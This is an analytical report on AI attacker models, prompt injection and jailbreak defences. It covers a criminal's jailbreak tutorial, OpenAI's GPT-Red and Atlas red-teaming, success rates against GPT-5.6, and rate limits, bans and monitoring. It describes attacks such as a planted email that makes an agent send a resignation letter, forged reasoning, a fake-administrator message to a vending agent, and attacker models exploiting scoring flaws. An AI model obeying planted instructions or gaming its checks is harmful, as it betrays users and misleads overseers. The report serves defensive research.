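On 13 March 2026, Trim posted a forum tutorial on getting past Claude Opus's safeguards. He wrote that his income depended on these methods and that, as a newcomer, he wanted to earn the forum's trust. He also told readers where to buy a Claude access key for $4 and which other models to try if Claude refused. He suggested, as a last resort, renting a server for $3 an hour to run an open-weight model with its refusals removed.

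On 21 June, Trim returned with a product called AI Pentest Checker, which scans websites for security weaknesses. It combines 14 other scanning tools with Claude Opus 4.8 and GLM-5, the open-weight model he had recommended in March. He offered free access to the first 50 testers and looked for partners to help him make money from it. (Mascellino (2026), in *Russian Hacker Turns Jailbroken Claude Into Pentest Platform*, a news article based on Maor's research, dates the tutorial to 31 March.)

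Maor calls this a commercially deployed platform, and Mascellino writes that Trim was selling it, but neither reports a sale. Much of the evidence comes from Trim's own posts, which also promoted him. Another forum member confirmed that his methods worked, but neither account includes an independent test.

The product attacks websites, not language models, and neither account suggests that a model wrote Trim's jailbreaks. The case shows demand for jailbroken models and that a newcomer can quickly find an audience for them, but it is not evidence of a trained attacker model. Trim could also use other models whenever Claude refused, so an attacker model might not have helped him much.

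### No confirmed case of a trained attacker model

No adversary with a model trained to attack other models appears in Google's two reports, Microsoft's account of how hackers get around safeguards, or Anthropic's September 2026 account of cyber operations. This finding doesn't cover OpenAI, Europol or national cyber agencies, which also publish on criminal uses of AI.

Google has made two broader statements about hackers, but neither rules out that they use attacker models. In February, it wrote that the state hacking and propaganda groups it tracks had made no direct attacks on frontier models during 2025. In May, it added that hackers had not yet achieved "breakthrough capabilities to bypass the core security logic of frontier models". Google evidently doesn't count an ordinary jailbreak as a direct attack, since the same reports describe state groups attempting them. An attacker model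 also needn't be a breakthrough, because it could produce ordinary jailbreaks faster than a person can.

The closest case is a Russian-speaking criminal group that Anthropic calls GTG-50020. The group used prompt injection to get access keys from an AI company's automated testing system. It then attacked about thirty AI companies in about four days with similar methods. The group wanted access to an unreleased Claude model but never got it.

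AI agents did much of GTG-50020's work, including searching for weaknesses and exploiting them. But Anthropic describes the group as repeating one successful attack with small changes, and doesn't say whether a model wrote the injected instructions. Even if one did, it could have been an ordinary commercial model with suitable instructions. Bitsight, another security company, reports that jailbreaks are becoming repeatable workflows with testing and retries. That could describe an attacker model, but also a simple script that works through a list of known jailbreaks.

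The lack of a confirmed case is only weak evidence that no adversary has a trained attacker model. An adversary can train one against practice targets on its own or rented computers, so the provider of the real target sees only the queries that follow. Anthropic drew on 832 accounts it had banned between March 2025 and March 2026 for one study of cyber misuse. Account activity can show that someone used a jailbreak, but often not how they came up with it. A burst of thousands of attempts would be easier to notice, but it could come from a trained model, a prompted model or a script. Some hackers also make their traffic harder to link together. Google found one Chinese group pooling accounts from several providers and another trying to automate account creation.

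How much the silence should count depends on how likely the reports were to reveal such a model. Let π be the probability someone gave to its existence before reading them, and d the chance that they would have revealed it if it existed. Then

P(exists | no report) = π(1 − d) / (π(1 − d) + 1 − π)

Someone who starts at 50% and thinks the reports would reveal such a model 80% of the time should lower their estimate to about 17%. If the reports would reveal it only 10% of the time, the estimate should fall only to 47%. Nobody knows this detection probability, d, but it is probably low for a careful state group. It would be higher for criminals who advertise their product on a forum, or who have Claude write their training code, because Anthropic could see that development work.

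There is also some reason to think that few criminals have tried to train attacker models, because those who want malware can switch to a more compliant model or split the task into harmless-looking requests, as HONESTCUE's developer did. Neither option helps someone who wants the data or access keys held by a particular company's AI system. If criminals do start training attacker models, they therefore seem more likely to use them first for prompt injection than for getting help with malware.

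### What building one would take

Anyone with an internet connection can get open-weight models and published methods. Several of the reward-trained attackers described earlier had only seven to nine billion parameters, so an adversary wouldn't need one of the largest models.

Computing power is a modest obstacle. Running a model continuously for a month would cost about $2,200 at the price Trim quoted. Training one by reward can cost more because the practice target and the judge also have to run. But GTG-50020 demanded between $1.5 million and $2.5 million after a single break-in, so a successful criminal group could probably afford the computing power.

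Skill is a bigger obstacle. Many of the training runs described earlier failed even though experienced researchers had designed them, and an attacker trained with a poor judge can learn to produce useless results. Sophos found forum members asking each other for help with basic setup. But it also found that more of them have been trying to hire AI specialists since the start of 2026, so a group without the skill may be able to hire someone who has it.

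Some adversaries already use similar techniques for other purposes. Microsoft reports that criminals have trained models to invent web addresses that look like those of real companies, with a second model judging whether each one looks authentic. Anthropic describes a Russian espionage group, GTG-20006, whose AI agents tested its malware against security products and rewrote it until the products no longer detected it. An attacker model uses much the same loop, with prompts in place of malware and a target model in place of the security product. Judging the malware was easier, though, because a security product either raises an alarm or doesn't.

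This kind of work also does not require a large organisation. Anthropic identified two members of a Chinese-speaking espionage group, GTG-10007, as undergraduate students. The group's AI agents searched security products for unknown flaws and tested their attacks on laboratory copies of those products.

Practising on a commercial product is harder because the provider can close accounts. A large organisation may be able to do it anyway. ThePrint reports that Anthropic accuses the Chinese company Alibaba of using more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts for more than 151 million exchanges with Claude between May and July 2026. That would be roughly 43,000 exchanges per account. The alleged purpose was to copy Claude's abilities, not to find jailbreaks, and a stream of forbidden requests would probably have been noticed much sooner.

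The table gives a rough judgement, based on these cases, of what different adversaries could do.

| Task | Lone criminal | Organised criminal group | State agency or large company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt an existing model with someone else's attack instructions | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Fine-tune an open-weight model on known jailbreaks | With good technical skills | Yes | Yes |
| Train by reward against an open-weight practice target | Only with specialist knowledge | Probably, if it can hire a specialist | Yes |
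| Practise at length on a commercial product | Unlikely | For as long as it can replace closed accounts | Probably |

Coding agents like those in *Claudini* may make both kinds of training easier for less skilled people, although experienced researchers set up that experiment.

### The dispute over publishing attack tools

Published research supplies much of what an adversary would need, though research groups differ in how much they release. Many academic groups release all their code. Scale AI published the method Kritz and colleagues used to turn commercial models into attackers, but not the conversation that got the models to comply. OpenAI trained an attacker model, GPT-Red, and keeps it inside the company.

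The main argument for openness is that defenders can't test a system against an attack they can't run. Large developers can build their own attacks, but a small company that builds on someone else's model may have no red team and depend on free tools such as garak. Openness also lets researchers check each other's claims. When Nguyen and colleagues reran published jailbreaks under different conditions, the ranking of two attacks reversed. Such checks are much harder if the original team keeps its code private.

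Secrecy may also achieve little. Scale AI defended publishing by arguing that the techniques were simple, that similar ones had already appeared and that any dedicated team would eventually find them. This is a reasonable argument for describing a method, but a weaker one for releasing finished prompts. Capable teams could write their own, but finished prompts could help teams that might not manage the extensive pretesting that Hagendorff and colleagues needed.

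Those who favour restraint can also point out that adversaries have used other public tools. Anthropic found that several of the hacking operations it disrupted used freely available attack frameworks, such as PentAGI, or modified versions of them. Google found a suspected Chinese group using two others, Hexstrike and Strix, against a Japanese technology company. Hexstrike was also a component of Xanthorox. These tools automate attacks on computer systems, not jailbreaks. These cases show that adversaries adopt useful public code, but not how much a public attacker model would add to what they can already do.

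Published attacks also help people find better ones. The *Claudini* agents, for example, used a library of earlier attacks to find better ones. Defenders who test their own models would benefit in the same way.

Whether a jailbreak can be fixed also matters. Security researchers often tell a software company about a flaw privately and publish only after it has had time to fix it. The provider of a closed model can block a jailbreak before the details are published, but nobody can update the copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. A fix for one jailbreak may also do little against an attacker model that can write others. Researchers and providers have no common standard for deciding which findings need this caution because, as Anthropic points out, there is no agreed framework for describing how severe a jailbreak is.

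A research group can release some of its work and withhold the rest. Releasing descriptions of methods and code for measuring results is easier to justify than releasing a trained attacker model or prompts that work on current products, because people who could not have made the model or the prompts could use them immediately. The group could share the riskier material privately with defenders it has checked. This would help established companies and universities more than small firms, which may find it harder to prove that they are defenders.

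## Attacker models built by defenders

A developer can use an attacker model to find flaws in a target model before release and to generate attacks for training the target. Human red-teamers also find flaws and write attacks, but they can't write enough for training. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues point out in *GPT-Red* (2026) that a model trained on a small collection of attacks soon learns to resist those attacks but stays vulnerable to an attacker who adapts.

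### From alternating rounds to self-play

Similarly, an attacker model that never changes is of little use for training the target once the target resists its usual tricks. OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* already noted in 2024 that automated red-teamers often repeated known strategies or came up with new ones that didn't work.

MART, a method that researchers at Meta published in 2023, improved the attacker and the target in rounds. In each round, the attacker wrote a batch of prompts and the target answered them. The researchers then fine-tuned the attacker on the prompts that had worked and the target on its own safe answers, and used the updated models in the next round. Neither model could adapt to the other's latest training until then.

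In Self-RedTeam, from 2025, the attacker and defender both learn continuously through self-play, with one language model taking both roles in turn. The model first plays the attacker and disguises a harmful request, then plays the defender and answers it. Reinforcement learning improves it at both roles. Wallace and colleagues count Self-RedTeam among the closest precedents for their own work.

Besides the attacker's weights, θ, self-play also adjusts the defender's, here called φ:

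- the attacker adjusts θ to raise its reward R_A(θ, φ)
- the defender adjusts φ to raise its reward R_D(θ, φ)

Self-RedTeam treats this as a zero-sum game, in which R_D = −R_A. If training reached a point where neither side could do better by changing only its own behaviour, no other attacker in the game would beat the defender more often than the one it had trained against. However, training is not guaranteed to reach that point, and the game includes only attacks that its rules allow and the attacker model can write.

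### The attacker for OpenAI's browser agent

ChatGPT Atlas is a web browser with an agent that reads pages, clicks and types for its user. Anyone who can email the user or put text on a web page can try a prompt injection on the agent. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (December 2025) describes an attacker model that the company trained with reinforcement learning to find such attacks before outside attackers do.

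The attacker could test a draft attack before committing to it. It sent the draft to a simulator, which ran the browser agent as if it had come across the injected text and returned a full record of the agent's reasoning and actions. The attacker then revised the draft and tried again. A developer can build the simulator around its own agent, so an attack developed this way should lose much less effectiveness when used on the product than one developed on an outsider's practice target.

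The record included the agent's private reasoning, which OpenAI doesn't show to customers. When the agent ignores an injected instruction, OpenAI's attacker can tell from this reasoning whether the agent recognised the text as an attack, overlooked it, or considered obeying it and decided against it. Each case calls for a different change to the attack draft. OpenAI hopes that access to the reasoning will keep it ahead of outside attackers. This access also means that the internal attacker's success rate would probably overstate what an outsider could achieve in the same number of attempts.

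In OpenAI's example, the attacker wrote an email telling the agent to send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. When the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent read the email and sent the resignation letter. According to OpenAI, the attacker could lead the agent through harmful tasks that took tens or even hundreds of steps, and it used some strategies that had not appeared in human red-teaming or outside reports. The post gives no success rates before or after the repairs.

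OpenAI trained a new version of the agent to resist the attacks and released it to all Atlas users. It also uses the records to improve monitoring and the agent's standing instructions. OpenAI can imitate techniques from real attacks and run them through the same process, but it still doesn't expect anyone to solve prompt injection completely.

### How OpenAI trained GPT-Red

GPT-Red, which OpenAI announced in July 2026, attacks many kinds of target. It started as GPT-5.5, OpenAI's best model at the time. Wallace and colleagues trained it with about as much computing power as OpenAI had used for reinforcement learning on its recent commercial models. They call this the largest documented safety training run.

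Most of the training scenarios were adapted from ordinary tasks that OpenAI already used for its models, such as searching the web, handling email and writing code. The software stops the defender partway through a task and lets the attacker change something an outsider could plausibly control, such as one search result or a few unimportant files. The attacker gets a goal, such as obtaining private data or deleting a directory. It can write and run programs, test drafts on the defender and read the results, which sometimes include a full record of what the defender did. Only the final attack counts towards the reward.

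Programs and judge models check that the final attack follows the rules, and an attack that breaks them earns no reward. Without this check, the attacker could learn to win by changing things that a real outsider couldn't.

With the same number of queries to the defender, an attacker succeeds more often if it tests drafts in sequence and learns from earlier ones than if it makes independent attempts. Wallace and colleagues found this using an attacker with no special training, and the advantage was clearest when the attacker was allowed more queries.

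In early trials with a single defender, the attacker often settled on one narrow kind of attack. Wallace and colleagues therefore used many defenders, including some that were highly robust to different types of attack. In one test, they trained an early version of the attacker against nine fixed defenders, then took attacks that had worked on one defender and tried them on the other eight. Many didn't transfer well, which suggests that the attacker had learned to look for each model's own weaknesses and relied less on a single kind of attack.

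Smaller experiments support training both sides at once. When the defender learned to resist a trick, the attacker's success rate fell, then recovered as the attacker found another. Later versions of the attacker did better against almost every version of the defender, so the attacker had not simply forgotten old tricks as it learned new ones. An attacker trained against a defender that stayed fixed did well mainly against that defender.

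Defenders that trained against a learning attacker also became more robust than those that trained against a fixed one, even when the fixed attacker could test its drafts. These experiments used a smaller defender and a narrower set of tasks than the full training run, so they don't show how large the benefit was for GPT-5.6.

### Why the defenders can't win by refusing everything

When the attack is hidden in an agent's task, the attacker earns a reward for a valid breach. The defender earns one for resisting the attack and still finishing the task. In simplified form:

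- attacker's reward = V × B
- defender's reward = (1 − B) × C

V is 1 if the attack follows the rules, B is 1 if it achieves the attacker's goal, and C is 1 if the defender completes the user's task. Otherwise, each is 0.

Because the reward includes C, a defender that refuses every task gets nothing. If the reward were only 1 − B, that defender would get the full reward every time, since it never follows an injected instruction, and training would push the model towards refusing everything. To score close to 1, a defender has to read the untrusted material, ignore the injected instruction and complete the task. One that resists 90% of attacks and completes the task in 80% of those cases averages 0.72.

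Wallace and colleagues reward the attacker only when it achieves its assigned goal, so the game is not zero-sum. If the attacker gained whatever the defender lost, it could win by making the defender's task impossible, for instance by blanking out the page the user had asked about. That would not show whether the defender obeys planted instructions.

GPT-Red's training also included some jailbreak scenarios, in which refusing is often the right answer. In these scenarios, the defender's reward rises as its reply becomes less harmful. This doesn't discourage it from refusing harmless requests, so it has to learn to answer those from other tasks. OpenAI's announcement, *GPT‑Red* (2026), reports that training against the attacker left the model's normal abilities unaffected. OpenAI also tested for excessive refusals, but the announcement gives no figures for abilities or refusals.

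The attackers also learned to exploit flaws in the scoring. In one scenario, the defender was told never to use certain special symbols. The attacker asked for a reply in Chinese, and the scoring program would count the Chinese characters as a violation. In another, the attacker requested such deeply nested data that the defender was likely to make a formatting mistake. Wallace and colleagues report that their attackers commonly used ambiguous cases like the first. Training a model to resist such tricks may improve its accuracy but does little for security.

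### Tests against people, a vending machine and a coding agent

To compare GPT-Red with human attackers, OpenAI made an internal copy of scenarios from a public prompt-injection competition held in late 2025. GPT-Red had not trained on these scenarios. Wallace and colleagues removed the human-written attacks and had GPT-Red write new ones against the same target, GPT-5.1. OpenAI reports that GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of the scenarios and the human attackers in 13%.

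Training accounts for only part of this difference. GPT-5.5, which had no special training as an attacker, roughly matched the human attackers when it wrote a single attack without access to the target. It did much better once it could test drafts, and GPT-Red did better still. The competition also required people to hide the attack from the user, so GPT-Red's task was easier if it didn't have to do the same. Wallace and colleagues caution that people may find kinds of attack that GPT-Red would not try.

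The most realistic test was on Vendy, an AI agent from the company Andon Labs that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office. Vendy talks to customers, sets prices and orders stock. GPT-Red received a description of the system and practised on a close simulation, where it could see the simulated agent's actions. It then attacked the live agent and achieved all three of its goals: getting the agent to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, to order an item worth more than $100 and offer it for $0.50, and to cancel another customer's order. The successful attack included false information suggesting that the message came from a trusted administrator.

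This shows that an attack can transfer from a simulation to a working product, and the breach was an action anyone could verify. But the example involved only one agent, and an outsider would first have needed to build an equally accurate simulation. OpenAI disclosed the weaknesses, and new safeguards were being tested at the time of the announcement.

Wallace and colleagues also gave GPT-Red ten data-theft tasks against a coding agent based on GPT-5.4 mini. They ran it three times and compared it with GPT-5.5 under the same conditions. Both made similar progress on the easy tasks, but GPT-5.5 then stalled while GPT-Red solved harder ones.

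### Where the 0.05% and the 3.8% come from

OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6, a family of three models called Sol, Terra and Luna. It reports that Sol, the most capable, fails on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections. The Decoder's *OpenAI is now using AI to attack its own AI* reports that about 3.8% of "stronger" prompt injections still succeed, which makes the two figures look like results for weaker and stronger versions of the same attack.

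The word "stronger" probably comes from OpenAI. The Decoder credits its chart to the company, and Cyber Security News (2026) reproduces an OpenAI chart labelled as showing robustness to the stronger attacks. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) cites results that OpenAI added to the model's system card on 3 August, in which Sol failed on about 0.05% of direct injections and 3.77% of indirect ones. The paper likewise reports that GPT-Red succeeded less than 4% of the time when it attacked GPT-5.6 in the copied competition scenarios. The 3.8% is therefore almost certainly the rate for indirect injections.

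In a direct injection, the user's own message tries to override the developer's instructions, such as a rule never to reveal a password. An indirect injection is hidden in material that the agent reads, and earlier sections called this kind "prompt injection". Direct attacks are easier to recognise, because the model can give the developer's instructions priority over the user's. In an indirect attack, the agent needs the surrounding material to do its job, so it must work out which parts are information and which are instructions planted by someone else.

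Familiarity may also contribute to the gap. The competition scenarios were new to GPT-Red, while Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that some of their direct tests resemble the training material.

Both rates are averages over single attempts, and the tests of indirect injections left out the filters and other safeguards around the model. TechRepublic notes that the rates don't give the probability of a breach in a real product. GPT-Red's 84% success rate against GPT-5.1 is the share of scenarios in which it succeeded, while its 3.8% rate against GPT-5.6 is the share of attempts, so the two figures can't be compared directly.

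### Whether the protection extends to other attackers

GPT-5.6 was trained on attacks that GPT-Red wrote after its own training had ended, so GPT-Red's weights never adapted to GPT-5.6. GPT-Red could still revise its drafts when it attacked the finished model. A harder test would keep training the attacker against GPT-5.6, as Hu and colleagues did with other targets, and then measure the rate again.

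Other tests of GPT-5.6 give higher rates. The table uses Sol's results where the source distinguishes the three models.

| Attack | Success rate | Source |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-Red's direct injections, average attempt | 0.05% | TechRepublic |
| GPT-Red's indirect injections, average attempt | 3.77% | TechRepublic |
| Saved direct attacks that imitate the model's reasoning | 4.1% | Wallace and colleagues |
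| Strong or unfamiliar indirect attacks held out of training | 11% to almost 50% | Wallace and colleagues |
| Indirect injections on another benchmark, one attempt | 3.1% | Schneier on Security |
| The same benchmark, within 15 attempts | 20.0% | Schneier on Security |

The held-out attacks are a better test of what GPT-5.6 learned than the 0.05% figure. Wallace and colleagues measured how often each of a set of GPT-Red attacks worked, then trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and tested it on the stronger half. They also held out some datasets and all of agentic coding. GPT-5.6 resisted between just over 50% and 89% of the attacks in these tests. Some of what it learned evidently carried over to attacks it had not seen, but its protection was far from complete. Scoring errors may account for some of the failures.

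MIT Technology Review's *Meet GPT-Red* reports a similar result from OpenAI. More than 90% of some of GPT-Red's strongest attacks worked on GPT-5, released in August 2025, but fewer than 23% worked on GPT-5.6.

GPT-5.6 also resisted every human-written attack saved from the 2025 competition, although the scoring wrongly counted one as a success. This is some evidence that training on a model's attacks also helps against attacks written by people. But the saved attacks were fixed texts aimed at older models, and were not adapted to GPT-5.6.

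The main evidence against broad protection comes from the benchmark that Schneier on Security quotes. Attackers succeeded within 15 attempts in 20.8% of cases against GPT-5.5 and 20.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's own tests showed clear improvement with each new model, but this benchmark showed almost none.

The three GPT-5.6 models also rank in opposite orders in the two sets of tests. In OpenAI's tests of indirect injections, the rates were 2.94% for Luna, 3.32% for Terra and 3.77% for Sol. On the other benchmark, they were 43.9% for Luna, 30.4% for Terra and 20.0% for Sol. The differences in OpenAI's tests are small and may be due to chance, but Luna's high rate on the other benchmark is hard to explain if its low rate against GPT-Red reflects general robustness.

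One possible explanation is that the GPT-5.6 models mainly learned to resist GPT-Red's style of attack. GPT-Red began as GPT-5.5 and trained against other OpenAI models, so the attacker and the defenders may share blind spots that another company's attacks would expose.

The benchmark result has weaknesses. The quoted passage appears to come from Anthropic, a competitor whose models did best. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of training against an attacker model, because OpenAI had used earlier versions of GPT-Red before GPT-5.6, starting with GPT-5.2 according to the paper or GPT-5.3 according to the announcement. GPT-5.5 may therefore already have gained most of the benefit that this benchmark shows. An independent group would need to test versions of the same model trained with and without GPT-Red's attacks.

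The protection also seems to be weaker where GPT-Red is a weaker attacker. MIT Technology Review reports that GPT-Red is not very good at attacks that use images or need a back-and-forth conversation. Wallace and colleagues confirm that it had less training on both, and on jailbreaks. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) includes a test with difficult jailbreaks spread over several messages, run without the safeguards around the model. Sol did about as well as GPT-5.5, so anything it had learned about prompt injection didn't clearly help there.

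OpenAI separately searched for universal jailbreaks, which work on many forbidden requests without changes, using a range of automated methods and more than 700,000 GPU hours (in Nvidia A100 equivalents). The best one it found let an attacker complete 10.0% of a set of cybersecurity tasks despite the safeguards, and further repairs cut this to 0%.

But the UK AI Security Institute found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity in every round of its testing, often within hours. Its testers could see details of the safeguards that ordinary users can't, including the monitoring system's reasoning. OpenAI worked to block the jailbreaks they reported, but the institute expected more testing to find similar ones. A 0% success rate for an attack the developer has already found and fixed is therefore weak evidence about attacks it hasn't found.

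An internal attacker model is still worth building. Its attacks exposed real faults, and training on those attacks made the faults much harder to exploit. GPT-5.1 resisted 5.2% of the saved attacks that imitate a model's reasoning, while GPT-5.6 resisted 95.9%. If the developer's own attacker rarely succeeds, that is good evidence that the model resists similar attacks, but testing it against other attackers requires people and models that had no part in the training. Jessica Ji of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told MIT Technology Review that the results looked very promising and that it would be useful to know where human testing is most needed.

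### Who first found the forged-reasoning attack

OpenAI presented one of GPT-Red's attacks as a new discovery. The attack plants text that looks like the target's private reasoning, so that the target treats the attacker's words as its own earlier conclusions.

MIT Technology Review later added a correction to its article after a team unconnected to OpenAI told the magazine that it had come up with a very similar attack at around the same time. The team's attack was part of a winning entry in a contest that OpenAI launched in August 2025 to find faults in gpt-oss-20b, one of its open-weight models. OpenAI replied that GPT-Red had found its version before the team first described its attack in a blog post, and OpenAI added an acknowledgement to the paper.

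The acknowledgement credits *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) with discovering the attack concurrently. The paper's measurements suggest that the attack works because the model mistakes forged reasoning for its own. In gpt-oss-20b, forged reasoning scored 79.1% on a measure of how much the model treats text as its own reasoning, and 3.2% on the matching measure of how much it treats text as a user's message.

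OpenAI's claim to have been first rests on its internal records, so outsiders can't check it. For security, the order matters less than how close together the two discoveries were. People working with a freely available model found much the same weakness as a company with far greater resources, so a developer that finds a flaw with its own attacker model can't assume it has long to fix the flaw before others find it.

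### Published work by other large developers

Anthropic, Google and Meta have published related work, though apparently nothing on the scale of GPT-Red. The model that audited Claude Opus 4.5 for Anthropic was given instructions but no special training as an attacker. Wallace and colleagues also cite Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 as an example of training that rewards a model for resisting attacks. The attacks in this kind of training come from people, prompted models or real incidents.

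GPT-Red's developers place Google's 2025 paper on defending Gemini against indirect prompt injection, along with Meta's MART, among methods that either prompt an attacker or train it on narrow goals in few settings. GPT-Red's jailbreak scenarios build on a more recent paper by Paulus and colleagues (2025), some of them at Meta, which treats safety training as a game between models. These descriptions come from a competitor, and any of the three companies may have a stronger attacker that it hasn't made public.

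Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had the lowest rate on the benchmark that Schneier on Security quotes. If independent tests confirm that result, developers can make a model robust without GPT-Red, though Anthropic may have used its own unpublished attacker.

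## Defences that make the search more expensive

An automated search for jailbreaks needs many attempts, feedback on which came closer, accounts that stay open while it runs, and a flaw that lasts long enough to use. Providers can make each of these harder to get. A measure can be useful without stopping every attack, because a search that takes a hundred times as long will put off some attackers and give the provider more chances to notice the others. But every measure also makes the service worse for legitimate users in some way, and most work only if the provider runs the model on its own computers.

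### Why tests on fixed attacks say little

Defences that only try to recognise or resist bad inputs have a poor record. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr and colleagues attacked 12 published defences. Most of their developers had reported attack success rates near zero, but they had tested against fixed sets of known attacks or general-purpose attack programs not adapted to the defence. For each defence, Nasr and colleagues chose the adaptive attack that seemed most likely to work, using gradient-based optimisation, reinforcement learning, search guided by a language model, or human attackers.

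| Kind of defence | Defences | Success rate of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Changes to the prompt | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching, RPO | Above 95% on all three |
| Training on known attacks | Circuit Breakers, StruQ, MetaSecAlign | 96% to 100% |
| Separate filters | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor, PIGuard | 71% on PIGuard, above 90% on the others |
| Checks that rely on a secret | Data Sentinel, MELON | Above 80% and 95% |

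The 95% success rate against MELON is for an attacker who knew exactly how the defence worked. A search without any of that knowledge still reached 76%, so keeping the design secret would have helped only a little.

MetaSecAlign allowed 2% of a benchmark's fixed attacks and 96% of the adaptive ones. A test on a fixed collection D measures something different from what a provider needs to know:

- fixed test: the success rate of the inputs in D
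- adaptive test: the highest success rate that any attacker can reach within a given budget

An adaptive attacker with enough attempts can also try the old attacks from the fixed test, so it does at least as well as that test and possibly far better. A trained attacker model is likely to do much better, because its training steers it away from inputs that the defence blocks. Nasr and colleagues point out that image-recognition systems trained on fixed attacks failed in the same way. Only training against attacks that kept adapting gave meaningful protection. OpenAI applied the same idea to language models with GPT-Red.

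A defence can withstand an automated attacker and still be insecure. The search attack succeeded in 69% of a selection of the scenarios, while the human participants collectively succeeded in all of them.

Nasr and colleagues assumed the attacker had plenty of computing power because they wanted to know whether each defence could be broken, not how much effort that would take. Their results therefore don't show how long the same attacks could continue against a service that counts failed attempts and closes accounts.

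### Many attempts

The simplest way to slow a search is a rate limit, a cap on how many queries an account may send in a given period. If one attempt in 10,000 succeeds, an attacker limited to 100 queries a day needs about 100 days on average. But a business that uses a model to process documents may send far more queries than that, so a limit low enough to stop a patient attacker would also make the service useless to many customers.

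Counting only suspicious queries is less intrusive than counting all of them. A filter that checks each exchange separately treats the ten-thousandth variation of a blocked request just like the first. Monitoring across queries can detect patterns such as a long series of blocked requests that differ only slightly.

In 2026, the UK AI Security Institute's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* reported that a fully automated attack had found universal jailbreaks against filters from Anthropic and OpenAI. The institute doubts that better filters alone would solve the problem. It recommends monitoring that combines traffic from many interactions, and several layers of defence so that an attacker can't succeed by attacking only one component. Anthropic and OpenAI have since developed countermeasures.

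A rough calculation shows why counting flags across queries is effective. Suppose a filter wrongly flags 0.05% of harmless queries, the rate for Anthropic's latest published design. A customer who sends 1,000 harmless queries would trigger an average of 0.5 flags. If false alarms were random, the chance of that customer triggering ten or more would be below one in a billion, whereas an automated search could easily trigger hundreds.

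False alarms fall mostly on people whose work resembles misuse, such as security researchers and biologists. If the filter flags 2% of a researcher's queries, 1,000 queries produce 20 flags, and a threshold of ten flags would catch the researcher as well as the attacker.

An attacker can also spread queries over several accounts, mix them with harmless ones or do most of the searching on a practice target. To link queries made days or weeks apart, the provider has to keep records of them, which some customers don't accept. Anthropic plans to let business customers store the data needed for its safeguards in cloud infrastructure they control. Until that system is ready, eligible customers can use Claude Fable 5.1 without any data retention, which presumably leaves Anthropic less history to search for patterns.

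### Informative feedback

A provider can slow an attacker down by keeping its filters' scores private and not revealing which safeguard blocked a request, though a refusal still gives the attacker some information. When Nasr and colleagues ran their search against filters, the attacker received each filter's confidence score as well as its verdict, so it probably needed fewer attempts than an outsider would. But the people in their competition succeeded with only limited feedback, and the institute's automated attack received only whether the filter had blocked each input.

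Hiding a filter's verdict from attackers also hides it from honest users, who then can't tell whether to reword a question, ask for an exemption or give up. As a compromise, Anthropic's cybersecurity filter for Fable 5 tells users when it has blocked a request and passes the request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, which answers instead. This also lets attackers see which requests the filter blocked.

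Hiding the safeguard completely would reveal even less. Anthropic tried this in June 2026 by hiding some of Fable 5's restrictions on helping to develop advanced language models. Users objected to the secrecy, and the company told Fortune (2026) that it had made the wrong trade-off and would make the restrictions visible.

According to LeoDex's *Anthropic Reverses Secret Claude Safeguard After AI Community Backlash*, Anthropic said that hidden safeguards could target misuse more narrowly and cause very few false alarms. Visible safeguards have to block more because people can get around them more easily. Anthropic's safeguards weren't aimed mainly at jailbreaks, but a provider deciding whether to hide its jailbreak filters faces the same choice between leaving users unaware that a filter has affected their answer and mistakenly blocking more requests.

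### Stable accounts

Bans turn a need for many attempts into a need for many accounts. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the provider closes an account after m failures, then

- chance of success per account = 1 − (1 − p)^m
- average number of accounts needed = 1 / (1 − (1 − p)^m)

If each attempt has a one in 1,000 chance of success and the provider bans an account after 20 failures, each account has about a 2% chance of producing a success, so the attacker needs about 50 accounts. If the provider notices only one failure in ten, an account lasts for about 200 failures and the attacker needs five or six accounts. These estimates assume that attempts are independent. An attacker model that learns from failures would need fewer accounts, because it can apply what it has learned to the next one.

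The UK AI Security Institute developed its automated attack using accounts that were exempt from bans. It expects that OpenAI would probably have closed a standard account after repeated flags. The attack therefore exposed a weakness in the filters that an ordinary customer would have had much more trouble exploiting.

A ban hurts an attacker less if they can easily get another account. Providers can make new accounts harder to get by asking for a payment card, a phone number or an identity document. These checks take time, collect sensitive data and exclude some people who have done nothing wrong. They also don't stop someone with a stolen access key, and closing that account punishes the key's owner. Bans deter legitimate researchers too, which is why Chen and colleagues left several leading models out of their tests.

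Even a large provider may know little about its users. On 12 June 2026, the US government imposed export controls on Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which required Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using them. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company suspended both models for everyone because it could not reliably check nationality in real time. Fable 5 returned to general use on 1 July.

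Identity checks can also reduce the burden on legitimate users, because a provider can relax its filters for people it has checked. Anthropic offers Mythos 5, the version of the same model with fewer safeguards, only to selected organisations. It has also set up an access programme for biology.

### A flaw that stays open

The export controls followed a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases, and announced it 18 days after the government's order. The classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. By Anthropic's account, the technique had given access only to routine defensive work that weaker models could also do, so the fix inconvenienced many programmers to correct a minor flaw.

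The 99% applies only to the technique in the report, so an attacker can go on to look for another. Let S be the average time an attacker needs to find a new jailbreak, and R the average time until the provider discovers and fixes it. If the attacker starts searching again after each fix, then

share of time with a working jailbreak = R / (S + R)

If an attacker takes ten days to find a jailbreak and the provider takes two days to find and fix the flaw, the attacker has a working jailbreak 17% of the time. If an attacker model cuts the search to one day, the share rises to 67%, and the provider would have to find and fix each flaw in under five hours to bring it back to 17%. Fixing a whole class of jailbreaks helps more than fixing a single one, because it ends the current breach and also makes the next search longer.

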